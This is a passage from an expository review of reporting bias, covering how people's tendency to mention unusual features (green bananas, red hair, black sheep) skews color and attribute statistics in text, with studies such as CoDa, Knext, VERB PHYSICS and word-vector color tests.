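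The average was about 0.8 points below the midpoint of the scale ("about half the time"). Parents of the youngest children mentioned typical features relatively more often, but even at 14 months the average was below the midpoint. In the doctoral dissertation *Remarkable Features*, Bergey (2023) extended the analysis to 4,779 combinations and found similar averages for parents (0.85 below the midpoint) and for British adults talking to each other (0.93 below).

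These ratings are weaker evidence of selective mention than they seem, because they cover only what people said. A parent who named the color of every passing car, with no preference for unusual ones, would still produce low ratings. No color accounts for even a third of new cars, so every phrase would be rated below "about half the time". A low average is expected for objects with many possible colors. For objects with one typical color, such as bananas and carrots, it would be a sign of selection, but the published averages combine all kinds of objects and adjectives. To measure how often people mention a color, researchers would also need to record the times they don't, such as when a parent hands over a banana without comment.

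*Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* (2026) found that adults doing the same task used more redundant color words when speaking to children than when speaking to adults, in both English and Spanish. The objects were shapes, which have no typical color, so the experiment didn't test whether adults also tell children that bananas are yellow. But it suggests that writing for children would give different color-word statistics from writing for adults.

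### Learning from what a speaker mentions

Because people tend to mention what is unusual, a listener can infer that a mentioned feature is less typical of the object. Bergey and Yurovsky (2021), in *Listeners use descriptive contrast to disambiguate novel referents*, showed people two cartoon aliens exchanging unfamiliar fruit. One alien asked for "the toma" or "the blue toma", and the participant then estimated what percentage of tomas on that planet were blue. In both cases the participant had seen one toma of that color and one of another. Among the 193 people in the analysis, estimates were about 12 percentage points lower when the alien had mentioned the color or size, with no reliable difference between the two features.

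People lowered their estimates even when the alien had two tomas and needed the color word to tell them apart. That may be an overcorrection, since the alien then had a reason to mention the color unrelated to how common it was.

In a follow-up with 197 people, Bergey added requests entirely in an alien language to measure what participants would guess without a usable description. Compared with that baseline, a plain "toma" raised the estimate by about 7.5 points, while "blue toma" left it almost unchanged. Much of the effect therefore came from the speaker not mentioning the color. Five- and six-year-olds may reason similarly, but the evidence is thin. Only 15 of 29 children understood the answer scale well enough to rate yellow bananas as more common than square cookies, though those 15 did judge mentioned features to be less common.

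In a simplified version of the reasoning, speakers mention a toma's color with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of tomas that have that color. A listener who started with no opinion and has seen one blue toma and one red one weights each possible share $p$ of blue tomas by $p(1-p)$, so $p$ averages 50%. If the speaker calls the blue one "the blue toma", the listener multiplies those weights by $1-p$, and the average falls to 40%. If the speaker calls it just "the toma", the listener multiplies them by $p$, and the average rises to 60%. Real participants' estimates moved less than this. But a child who reasoned this way would learn something about the typical color of bananas each time someone called a yellow one just "the banana".

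### From a shared scene to a page

A reader doesn't see the toma. Suppose that 80% of tomas are blue and 20% are red, and that speakers follow the same rule. Out of 100 tomas:

| | Speaker states the color | Speaker says only "toma" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tomas | 16 | 64 |
| Red tomas | 16 | 4 |

Someone who is present sees that 64 of the tomas mentioned without a color are blue and 4 are red, while someone reading a transcript sees only "toma" without a color 68 times, "blue toma" 16 times and "red toma" 16 times. These counts would be the same if 80% of the tomas were red, so the reader can't tell whether most tomas are blue or red, as with the yellow and green bananas earlier. The inference that works for Bergey's participants depends on seeing the colors that the speaker leaves out, which a text-only learner can't do.

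The mention rates may not carry over to writing either. In a reference game, a color word can help the listener find the object faster. The reader of a novel isn't searching for anything, so the writer doesn't have this reason to state ordinary colors. If word order explains why English speakers state more colors than Spanish speakers, that difference should also shrink in print. Writers probably have more reason than speakers to mention unusual colors, though. Rubio-Fernández cites a study in which storytellers specified atypical objects more often when their listeners couldn't see the picture. Both changes would skew the colors mentioned in books further toward the unusual than those mentioned in conversation.

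Experimenters also decide which objects people talk about, while writers choose their own subjects and have their own reasons for describing them. Someone advertising a used car usually mentions its color, whatever it is, because buyers want to know, but a reporter describing a crash may write only "car".

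## Counting words: what large text collections say about objects

Someone who counts words in advertisements and crash reports has no record of the cars themselves, so researchers need facts they already know to check how misleading the counts are. Gordon and Van Durme took some of these facts from common knowledge, such as that people have spleens, and others from government statistics.

### Spleens, murders and red hair

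Gordon and Van Durme used counts from two sources. One was Google's Web 1T collection, which lists how often short sequences of words occurred on the web around 2006. Their counts for car and plane crashes came from this collection. The other source was Knext, the program that extracts claims from text. Knext works out the grammar of a sentence, removes the particulars and keeps the rest as a possibility, so a report of one woman hugging her brother becomes "a person may hug a person". Its database held 73 million different claims from newspapers, novels, Wikipedia, blogs and other sources. For body parts, Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases like "my spleen" and "her eyes" in the web text, and for actions they counted the verbs.

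| | Web text | Knext |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| Spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| Exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| Was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| Was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

In the web text, phrases about eyes are about 390 times as common as phrases about spleens. "Murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", although everyone breathes all day and very few people commit murder. "Inhaled" occurs nearly six times as often as "exhaled", although people do both about equally often, perhaps because writers also use "inhaled" for smoke and fumes.

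Knext reverses the order of murder and breathing because it discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim, since murdering requires one, not because it is closer to the truth. It makes the distortion much worse for punctuality, which lateness outnumbers by about 15 to 1 in the web text and by more than 2,000 to 1 in Knext. A program that extracts claims can therefore add its own distortion, and anyone correcting for what writers leave out would have to correct for the program too.

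In the United States in 2006, motorcyclists had one crash for every 122,000 miles, and airplanes had one for every 80 million. Yet phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common in text as phrases for motorcycle crashes. People also write more about winning than losing. "Won the race" occurs six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

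Hair is the closest of these examples to the color of cars, because people's hair comes in several colors and readers can't assume which. "Brown hair" occurs 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times. Red accounts for 39% of the two counts combined, but even among the Irish only about 10% of people have red hair. A learner using these counts would correctly infer that brown hair is more common than red, but would greatly overestimate how many people have red hair.

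### Five hypotheses about what people report

Gordon and Van Durme propose five hypotheses to explain these patterns:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of what they say. They mention a man with one leg, but not a man with two.
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even if it is unsurprising.
3. People leave out trivial facts, even unusual ones.
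4. Reporting bias varies by genre. Sports pages report far more games than crimes.
5. Some basic knowledge hardly ever appears in text, because people are born with it, learn it before they can speak or pick it up along with the words. Examples are that solid things tend to keep their shape and color, and that nothing can be both above and below the same thing.

The second hypothesis explains that people write "brown hair" at all because hair matters when describing a person. The first explains why they mention red hair disproportionately often for how common it is.

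Gordon and Van Durme offer these hypotheses, with examples, as a starting point for further study. Together the hypotheses are hard to refute, because if a phrase is rarer than expected, the fact may be too obvious or too trivial to mention, and if it is more common, people may find the fact surprising or valuable. Predicting the count for "blue car" would require separate measurements of how much people expect blue cars and how much they care about them.

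Frequency might still help to separate sensible claims from nonsense. In an earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims, judges rated claims as more acceptable if Knext had extracted them at least two times rather than once. Extractions beyond the second made almost no difference to the ratings.

Some high counts also come from repetition. Knext extracted the claim that lies may be true from many mentions of the film *True Lies*, and the claim that pigs may fly from the expression "when pigs fly." Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting only distinct mentions, or giving more weight to a claim that appears in several constructions. Neither method would correct the count for "green banana," which many people write independently.

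### Black sheep

Most sheep are white, but "black sheep" is about 25 times as common in English text as "white sheep". The ratio is about 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French. In Korean, "white sheep" is about 1.5 times as common as "black sheep".

The color of sheep can't explain differences that large. Many English uses of "black sheep" have nothing to do with sheep, because the phrase is an idiom for the disgrace of a family and appears in film titles. By contrast, a writer who mentions a green banana has usually seen or imagined one. The formula for text frequency assumes that "black sheep" refers to a sheep that is black, so when it doesn't, the count includes phrases that no mention rate can account for. Names have the same effect. "Red cloud" is slightly more common in English than "white cloud", partly because of a famous Sioux leader called Red Cloud.

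A learner can't reliably find an object's typical color by reversing the rule and choosing a color people don't mention. For sheep, the reversed rule would give black in Korean. It would also give purple in every language, since people mention purple sheep even less often than white ones.

General statements are a better guide to an object's typical color. In 2016, a Google search returned 64 results for "most sheep are white" and two for "most sheep are black". One of the two called the statement untrue, and the other was about sheep with black faces. But 64 results is very few for the whole web, and people have less reason to write such sentences about objects without a proverb about them.

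### How CoDa records what people believe

To measure how often phrase counts go wrong, Paik and colleagues needed more than a few well-chosen examples, so they built CoDa (the Color Dataset), a large set of objects with known colors.

They started with the objects labeled in Open Images, a large collection of photographs, and removed any that appeared fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia, such as "dog bed", which appeared 19 times. That left 687 objects. They then removed words for people, broad categories such as "food", transparent things such as windows, and names longer than two words, which left 521.

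Workers in the United States on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the name of each object and rated how often it comes in each of the eleven basic colors, on a scale from 1 to 5. They could skip an object they weren't sure about. Paik and colleagues turned each worker's ratings into shares that add up to 1 and averaged them across workers. On average, workers chose 6.2 colors per object.

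To catch careless workers, Paik and colleagues included spinach in every batch of 25 objects and rejected the batch unless the worker rated spinach more than 50% green. They also removed ten ratings that went against the object's average rating. One worker had rated stop signs as equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

For each object, they listed the color shares from largest to smallest, ignoring which color each share belonged to. A clustering program then grouped objects with similar lists, so carrots and spinach fall into the same group although one is orange and the other green. The three groups contain 198 single-color, 208 multi-color and 115 any-color objects, with cars in the last group.

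CoDa records what people believe about colors, and its rating scale affects the numbers. Suppose a worker gives lemons a 5 for yellow and a 2 for green. The conversion makes lemons 71% yellow and 29% green, which is probably not what the worker thinks. CoDa's actual figure for lemons is 73% yellow. If a worker selects two colors, one can get at most five times the share of the other. White cars outnumber blue ones by 4.8 to 1 in the 2025 production figures, so a worker who rated those two colors accurately would be near the limit of the scale.

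Language also seems to have influenced some answers. For wine, red, white, pink and purple together made up 90% of the answers, and yellow made up 10%. White wine is pale yellow, so many workers must have based their answers on its name. An example entry in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CoDa* lists rulers as 31% brown, 30% yellow and only 2% gray, although steel rulers are common.

Another difficulty is that the eleven colors don't include silver, the color of steel rulers. A worker who pictures a silver car has to call it gray or white, or leave it out. In the production figures, gray and silver together are as common as white, so the "correct" first choice for cars could depend on how workers treat silver.

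The workers' answers also depend on where they live. Paik and colleagues note that carrots come in more colors in parts of Asia than in the United States, and that the color of American fire hydrants varies from place to place.

### Colors in books, Wikipedia and questions about pictures

Paik and colleagues compared these beliefs with phrase counts from three collections: Google's digitized books, Wikipedia, and VQA, a set of questions that people wrote about pictures. For each object $o$, they calculated how often a color word comes directly before its name:

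$$\text{color share} = \frac{\sum_c n(c\ o)}{n(o)}$$

Here $n(c\ o)$ is the count for a phrase such as "red car", $n(o)$ is the count for "car", and the sum covers the eleven colors. They also calculated how closely the distribution of colors in the phrases matched the one in CoDa. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

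$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The figures below are averages over the objects in each group.

| Collection | Objects | Mentions with a color | Top-1 accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books | Single-color | 5.6% | 43.9% | 0.27 |
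| | Multi-color | 9.7% | 30.3% | 0.23 |
| | Any-color | 20.3% | 33.9% | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia | Single-color | 1.5% | 25.3% | 0.37 |
| | Multi-color | 1.9% | 23.6% | 0.31 |
| | Any-color | 3.0% | 19.1% | 0.23 |
| VQA | Single-color | 0.7% | 16.7% | 0.38 |
| | Multi-color | 2.2% | 21.2% | 0.35 |
| | Any-color | 2.6% | 27.8% | 0.29 |

The first column of figures is the clearest evidence in the study that people leave out predictable colors. In all three collections, writers name the color of an any-color object more often than that of a single-color one, and in books they do so nearly four times as often. Writers also name a color before any-color objects almost seven times as often in books as in Wikipedia, which is consistent with Gordon and Van Durme's fourth hypothesis. Captions differ from both. Kamath and colleagues report that "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a large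 collection of images from the web.

These omissions lower top-1 accuracy. Even in books, the color that most often precedes the name of a single-color object is correct for only 44% of those objects, compared with about 9% for random guessing among eleven colors. For example, "green banana" is 4.32 times as frequent as "yellow banana" in the books. If 90% of bananas are yellow and 7% are green, writers would have to mention a banana's color about 56 times as readily when it is green as when it is yellow to produce that ratio. Part of the difference may arise because "green banana" is also the name of a separate ingredient in many cuisines.

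Divergence is lower for any-color objects partly because of how the measure works, so the divergence column doesn't by itself show that text is a better guide to them. With natural logarithms, a learner that knows nothing and gives each of the eleven colors an equal share would have a divergence of about 0.23 for lemons, assuming the colors other than yellow split the remaining 27% evenly, about 0.12 for rulers, whose colors are more spread out, and zero for an object that people believe comes equally in every color. The divergence for cars could therefore be small even if the phrase counts contained little information about them. Top-1 accuracy has the opposite problem because, as Paik and colleagues point out, it favors objects with few possible colors.

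Rank correlations are less sensitive to this because they compare only the order of the colors. In books, Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averages 0.35 for single-color objects, 0.38 for multi-color ones and 0.34 for any-color ones. Any-color objects therefore score slightly lower than single-color ones on this measure, although Paik and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy as the only exception to the pattern. The differences are tiny compared with the variation among objects within each group. The study shows that writers mention the colors of things like cars more often, but it gives much weaker evidence that the colors they mention are more representative.

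Researchers still use raw counts to assign colors to objects. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) takes the two colors that co-occur most often with each of 1,146 nouns in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, and labels them the noun's primary and secondary colors. This is reasonable because the paper studies a language model's associations with a noun, which come from text. Gordon and Van Durme make a similar point about programs that work out grammar, which depend on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" rather than how often cats meow. The label "primary color" would mislead only if taken to describe the objects.

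### Counting blue cars

Paik and colleagues report averages for whole groups, with no separate counts for "blue car", "red car" and "white car", but the group average allows a rough calculation. It assumes that writers name the color of 20% of cars, about the average for any-color objects in books, that real cars have the production shares of 2025, and that writers name every color except blue at the same rate. For "blue car" to appear as often as "white car", writers would then have to name the color of about 80% of blue cars and 16% of all others. It is hard to see why they would mention blue so much more often.

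But writers may mention color much less often for cars than for the average object in the same group. If they named the color of only 5% of cars, rates of about 20% for blue cars and 4% for the rest would be enough. Those rates are easier to imagine, although the first is still nearly five times the second. The rarer color words are in a collection, the fewer possibilities the overall rate rules out.

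With color names, people can count different names as well as mentions. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) compares the names of car paints with those of crayons and cosmetics by assigning each name to a region of color. The car names cluster in blue and the neutral colors. Blue is the most over-represented group, with a lift (the ratio of observed to expected frequency) of 3.27, followed by dark gray with 2.04.

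A learner that counted each paint name once would therefore rate blue as far more common than it is in the production figures. A manufacturer that offers five blues and one white may still sell mostly white cars. Paint names are only a small part of what people write about cars, but they show how text could link cars to blue even if every car's color were described correctly.

Some databases try to separate different senses of "typical". The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *car*, an entry in a collection of common-sense statements drawn from text, scores the statement that cars are black separately for whether it is plausible, typical, remarkable and salient. The entry's related colors are white, red and yellow. A system that counts phrases has only one number for all four properties, even though a color can score high on one and low on another. For example, a yellow car is plausible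 and fairly remarkable, but not typical.

### Sentences that reveal what writers assume

A learner could look for sentences that reveal what people normally leave unsaid, instead of correcting the counts. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and suggests that people normally do. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break. "The tree had no branches" would be odd to write unless trees usually had them. Incidental descriptions can also help. "The man I met yesterday" shows that people meet men, although no one would write a sentence just to say so.

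These sentences are informative because people tend to mention what is unusual, the same habit that makes phrase counts misleading. When someone mentions a tree with no branches, the word "no" shows that trees usually have them. Color adjectives are less helpful. From "Molly handed me a blue pencil", Gordon and Van Durme conclude only that pencils are probably not always blue, which leaves open which color is usual. "The banana was green, but I ate it anyway" is slightly more informative because it suggests that people don't normally eat green bananas, but a reader would still need to know that the alternative is yellow.

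*Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that collects such expectations. It searches grammatically analyzed text for eight patterns built around expressions such as "but didn't", "yet" and "hoping to". When it finds an expectation that wasn't met, it removes or adds "not" and turns the sentence into a rule. From a sentence about a ship that ran out its guns but didn't fire, it derives the rule that if a ship runs out its guns, it may fire a shot.

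The word "but" can mark an unmet expectation or only contrast a good quality with a bad one. The program turns "She was poor but proud" into the rule that a poor woman may not be proud. Treating "very clever but eccentric" the same way would wrongly give the rule that clever men may not be eccentric. The program therefore looks up both adjectives in a dictionary of positive and negative words, and if one is positive and the other negative, it doesn't negate the second.

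Two judges rated 100 rules that the program had drawn from personal stories on blogs, on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, so both leaned toward agreement, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.55. One of the better rules was that someone who texts a man may get a reply. One of the worse rules was that a girl who sits down in a common room may be hoping to avoid pointless conversations.

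Each rule usually comes from a single sentence. Gordon and Schubert explain that they are unlikely to find the same pair of clauses again in another construction, so they can't use repetition to filter out mistakes. This is less of a problem for color, because an object and a color make a much shorter and more common combination. The evaluation doesn't show how much of people's everyday knowledge the eight patterns would recover, even in a very large collection.

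Gordon and Schubert's follow-up, *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (2012), applied the idea to how often people do things. Direct statements are a poor guide, since writers use "daily" for surprising events such as clashes between students and security forces. Complaints are more useful. Nobody complains of not having slept for two hours, so "Bob hasn't slept in two days" suggests that people sleep more often than every two days.

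The program combines three types of evidence:

- explicit frequencies, such as "every week" or "our weekly meeting"
- disappointed expectations, such as "hasn't slept in two days", which show that people expect the event at least that often
- the last or next occurrence, such as "I took a shower last year", which suggests that the event happens at most that often

For disappointed expectations, the method starts with the shortest interval and moves to a longer one only if the longer one has at least two-thirds as many matches, so a few people claiming not to have slept in weeks don't change the answer. It then chooses between the intervals from the two types of evidence with the most matches. If these intervals are far apart, it picks the one with more matches, which also guards against exaggeration.

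Two judges rated 200 of the resulting claims on the same scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better, and their averages were 2.45 and 2.46. When the program answered "daily" for everything, the averages were 3.06 and 3.51, both worse than "unsure". Coverage was weaker. The judges thought 30 of 100 activities that the program had classed as not regular could reasonably count as regular. Gordon and Schubert released frequencies for 10,000 claims about activities.

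This comes closer to what a learner needs for cars than the "but didn't" rules do, because it estimates how often something happens and partly accounts for why people mention it. But it relies on people complaining when too much time passes, and people don't complain that a parking lot had no white cars.

### What verbs imply about size and weight

Writers also unintentionally reveal facts through their choice of verbs. No one needs to write that a house is bigger than a person, but "Tyler entered his house" implies it, because people can't enter things smaller than themselves. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *VERB PHYSICS*, used such clues to compare objects by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed.

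Forbes and Choi took 100 common verbs, 813 patterns containing them, such as "x threw y", and 3,656 pairs of objects that appear together in those patterns. For each attribute, crowd workers judged whether x is usually greater than, less than or about equal to y. Forbes and Choi then built a network with one node for each pair of objects and one for each verb pattern. If people write about a person throwing a basketball, a link connects the person–basketball pair to "x threw y" and pushes the two nodes toward the same answer.

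Facts about objects can then inform facts about verbs, and vice versa. If the network starts with the fact that people are bigger than basketballs, it assigns a higher probability to throwers being bigger than what they throw. That in turn makes it more likely that people are bigger than some other object they throw. Further links connect similar verbs, similar objects and related attributes such as size and weight. The network uses belief propagation, in which each node repeatedly updates its probabilities based on those of its neighbors.

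Unlike a learner that has only text, the network needs some answers to start with. Forbes and Choi gave it 5% of the answers of the kind it had to predict, and either 5% or 20% of the other kind. Given the answers for 20% of the object pairs, it predicted what verbs imply with 75% accuracy. A simpler classifier that used word vectors, lists of numbers computed from the words that appear near each word, reached 66%, and always giving the most common answer reached 44%. For object pairs, given the answers for 20% of the verb patterns, the network reached 70%, the classifier 66% and the most common answer 51%. With 5% of the other kind of answer, the network did no better than the classifier on either task.

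These figures leave out the hardest cases. Forbes and Choi kept a comparison only if at least two of three workers agreed on an answer, and dropped it if the workers agreed that there was no general relation. This left 52% to 76% of the verb patterns and 60% to 71% of the object pairs, depending on the attribute. Some remaining errors came from verbs with several meanings, such as "catch". A fielder who catches a runner is probably the faster of the two, but a ball moves faster than the person who catches it.

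The results still support the idea that text contains facts its writers never state. Accuracy improved most for what verbs imply about size, from 55% to 74%, and didn't improve for speed, where always giving the most common answer was already 88% accurate. But color wasn't among the five attributes, and the method would be hard to extend to it. Size and weight affect which verbs people use because they limit what people can do with an object, whereas people drive, park and wash blue cars in the same way as white ones.

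## Word vectors and typical attributes

Forbes and Choi's network learned from the verbs that people use with an object's name. A word vector is built from those verbs and nearly all the other words around the name. Word vectors were a standard way for computers to represent words before large language models, and much of the research on whether they capture typical attributes dates from that time.

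Research on learning typical attributes from text began with two conflicting expectations, which *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (Bruni, Tran and Baroni, 2014) describes. One is that text should contain much of what people learn by looking. More dogs are brown than pink, for example, so people talk about brown dogs more often. The other is that text may omit attributes that are too obvious to mention. Few people bother to write that bananas are yellow, so a learner might gather from text that bananas are tropical and edible without learning their color.

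### From counts to vectors

To make a simple word vector, choose a list of context words and count how often each one occurs within a set distance of the target word. The row of counts is the vector. Here is an invented example with only four context words:

| | fly | nest | paint | dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| raven | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| white | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

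The usual measure of how close two vectors $u$ and $v$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

With counts, the cosine is 1 when the two rows are proportional and 0 when the words share no contexts. "Crow" and "raven" have a cosine of almost exactly 1, even if no sentence in the collection contains both. The main advantage over counting pairs is that a learner that has never seen "black" next to "raven" can still treat ravens much like crows. A table of phrase counts gives no information about a phrase that never occurs.

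The disadvantage shows up with colors. "Black" and "white" have a cosine of 0.99, because people paint things and make dresses in both colors. "Crow" has a cosine of 0.139 with "black" and 0.140 with "white", so a learner that picks the nearest color word would label crows white.

Adding "black" to the list of context words doesn't necessarily bring the vectors for "crow" and "black" closer together, even if "black crow" is a common phrase. The vector for "crow" gains an entry for how often "black" occurs near "crow", but the cosine multiplies that entry by the matching one for "black", which is how often "black" occurs near another "black".

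Researchers usually reweight the counts first, so that words that occur near everything don't dominate. A common weight is pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

Here $P(c \mid w)$ is the share of context word $c$ among the words near $w$, and $P(c)$ is its share in the whole collection. The ratio of the two is almost the same as the one Bordalo and colleagues use for stereotypes, applied to text. If "blue" and "white" occur equally often near "car", but "white" is twice as common in the collection overall, "blue" gets the higher weight. A vector built this way reflects which colors are distinctive of writing about cars more than which colors are most frequent in it. Of the four readings of "cars are typically blue", it most closely matches the one that compares cars with other things.

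Later methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, compress this information into a few hundred numbers per word. Word2vec adjusts the numbers until a word's vector predicts its neighbors well, and GloVe adjusts them until the vectors approximately reproduce the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts.

### Fifty-two nouns and eleven colors

Bruni, Boleda and colleagues (2012), in *Distributional Semantics in Technicolor*, tested whether the color word whose vector is nearest to a noun's vector is the right one. Two of them agreed on a characteristic color for each of 52 concrete nouns, such as black for crows, gray for fog and green for parsley. They left out things with more than one color, such as zebras, and things with no obvious color, such as computers, a rule that would also exclude cars.

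For each noun, they ranked the eleven basic color words by cosine similarity to the noun and recorded the rank of the correct color. They built their own text vectors for 30,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives from about 2.7 billion words of web pages and Wikipedia. They also built vectors from 100,000 pictures that people had tagged with words.

| Vectors built from | Right color first (of 52) | Median position |
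|---|---|---|
| Text: documents that contain the word | 7 | 3 |
| Text: grammatical relations | 9 | 3 |
| Text: 20 words on either side | 11 | 3 |
| Text: 2 words on either side | 13 | 5 |
| Pictures: local features, such as parts of objects | 15 | 3 |
| Pictures: color only | 27 | 1 |
| Tags: other tags on the same pictures | 15 | 4 |
| Tags: pictures that carry the tag | 37 | 1 |

Random guessing would rank the right color first for about five nouns and give it a median rank of 6. All the text models did better, but only slightly. Of these, the model with the 2-word window ranked the right color first most often, but it also had the worst median, ranking the right color fifth or lower for half the nouns.

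The color-only picture model sorts pixels into 128 kinds by color and counts how often each kind occurs in the pictures with a given tag. It is crude compared with newer image models, but it got twice as many nouns right as the best text model. Adding text vectors to it didn't increase the number of nouns it got right. The model of local features, which also registers color, labeled pigs brown instead of pink, perhaps because it picked up the color of the places where pigs stand.

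The best model recorded only which pictures carried each tag and didn't use the pixels. Its vectors for "crow" and "black" were similar if people had often given both tags to the same picture. Like models trained on text, it relied on which words occur together, but people had written these words to label what they were looking at.

The tags came from the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture online and score when they type the same word. They can't communicate, so each tries to type what the other is most likely to think of. This reverses the incentive behind Grice's maxim, which leads writers to leave out "yellow" because readers will assume it. A player types "yellow" because the partner will probably type it too. Once enough pairs have agreed on a word for a picture, later players can't use it, so if "banana" is ruled out, they need another word for something obvious about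 bananas.

The reason for writing explains only part of the difference. The other tag model used the same tags but compared words by the other words they appeared with, as the text-window models do, and it got only 15 nouns right. Much of the advantage therefore came from counting direct co-occurrence. But the text model that recorded which documents contain each word also counted direct co-occurrence, and it got only 7. In a long document, "black" may describe something other than the crow, whereas a tag list averages four words, all about one picture. In these results, co-occurrence was the best guide to an object's color when it was counted directly and the writers were labeling what they saw.

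Bruni and colleagues leave out an obvious comparison with direct counts of phrases like "black crow" in the same text. They tried this in a preliminary version and got promising results, but dropped it because counts can't generalize to pairs that never occur together. In Paik and colleagues' study, phrase counts from books gave the right color for 44% of single-color objects, while the figure for the best text vectors here was 25%. The objects and text collections differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the failure comes from the way vectors compare words rather than from what the text contains.

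Text vectors did better at recognizing when a color word isn't literal, as in "black sheep". Bruni and colleagues took 342 common phrases, such as "white towel" and "white wine", and checked whether the vectors for the color and the noun were closer in the literal ones. Text vectors with a 20-word window separated the two groups about as well as the best picture model, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Text vectors worked for black and green, whose nonliteral uses often concern race and ecology, but not for blue and red, where phrases like "blue note" and "red meat" have no common topic. The tag model that had done best on the nouns was much weaker here, because players also tag white wine "white".

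### Which attributes vectors capture

Colors may be a special case, so other researchers looked at attributes of every kind. *Concepts and properties in word spaces* (Baroni and Lenci, 2008) compared the top ten properties of each of 44 nouns from four sources: lists people wrote when asked to describe the thing, tags from the ESP Game, and two text models. One text model returned the nearest words, which for "car" were "van" (cosine 0.75), "driver", "vehicle", "park" and "motorist". People's five most frequent answers for cars were that they are used for transportation and have wheels, four wheels, doors and an engine. Neither list contains a color, as one would expect for an object that can be any color.

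The nearest-word model returned mostly related things, such as cats for dogs, rather than properties, such as tails. Baroni and Lenci explain that "dog" and "cat" occur in the same contexts, while "dog" and "tail" occur near each other but rarely in the same narrow context.

Their other text model searched for phrases that link a noun to a possible property, and ranked properties by the number of different constructions instead of the number of occurrences. "Year of the tiger" is more frequent than any phrase about a tiger's tail, but it is a single construction, while people write "tail of the tiger", "tigers have tails" and "tigers with tails". The same procedure would give less weight to an idiom like "black sheep". The model linked "grass" to "green", and about 40% of the constructions it found for that pair were statements like "grass is green" rather than "green grass". People sometimes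 state obvious properties, and counting different constructions gives those statements more weight.

Even so, both text models missed almost all parts and surface properties, such as the wheels of a car or the yellow of a banana. The image tags didn't have this problem, but 30% of the properties drawn from them weren't typical of the object, compared with 11% and 7% for the text models. For example, "sky" was a top property of elephants, because people photograph elephants outdoors.

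A word's vector may contain information that a nearest-word test misses. Rubinstein and colleagues (2015) therefore trained programs to predict attributes from word vectors. They found that the vectors capture what kind of thing something is, such as a bird, significantly better than its other attributes. Collell and Moens (2016), in *Is an Image Worth More than a Thousand Words?*, did the same for 400 objects and 43 attributes, seven of them colors, and also tested vectors from an image-recognition network. The image vectors were generally better for predicting color, form and motion, and the text vectors for predicting function and general knowledge, such as whether something is dangerous.

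In *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, Lucy and Gauthier (2017) ran a larger test with 597 objects and 775 attributes that people had listed for them. For each attribute, they trained a classifier to predict from an object's vector whether the object has the attribute, and scored it from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. They compared the median score for perceptual attributes with the median for attributes of kind and function. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference, where a positive number means perceptual attributes had the lower median.

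| Vectors | Words of training text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web pages | 840 billion | 7.7 to 24.0 |
| word2vec, news | 100 billion | 7.1 to 20.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 6 billion | −1.3 to 15.7 |

The gap is clear for the two larger collections and uncertain for the smallest, so there is no sign that more text closes it. But scores vary widely among visual attributes. "Has legs" and "has an engine" were among the easier ones, while "is triangular" and "is curved" scored below 50. General-knowledge attributes, which Lucy and Gauthier left out of the comparison because the category was too mixed, had the lowest median of any category. "Perceptual" therefore only loosely describes what vectors miss.

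The human descriptions used as the answer key also have a reporting bias. People asked to describe a dog don't mention that it has a head, so a classifier that correctly predicts a head would lose points. Lucy and Gauthier think these omissions may have lowered their scores in every category. The bias is milder for color, since people asked to describe a banana say that it is yellow.

These classifiers also learn from labeled examples, which the learner in question doesn't have. Someone has to tell the program which objects are yellow before it can guess the color of others. It may then label bananas correctly because they are fruit, like lemons, and get limes wrong for the same reason. A good score would show that the vectors contain clues to color, but a learner without labels would still have to work out what the clues mean.

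Results from more recent tests are also mixed. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, predicted people's ratings from word2vec vectors and from those of BERT, an early language model. Predictions were very good for shape and modest for brightness, and replacing "charcoal" with "the brightness of charcoal" didn't help. In the earlier work they review, vectors predicted fairly well how relevant color is to a concept, but Sommerauer and Fokkens got poor results when they tried to predict attributes such as being yellow. A vector may therefore show that color matters for bananas without showing which color they are.

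### A line from small to large

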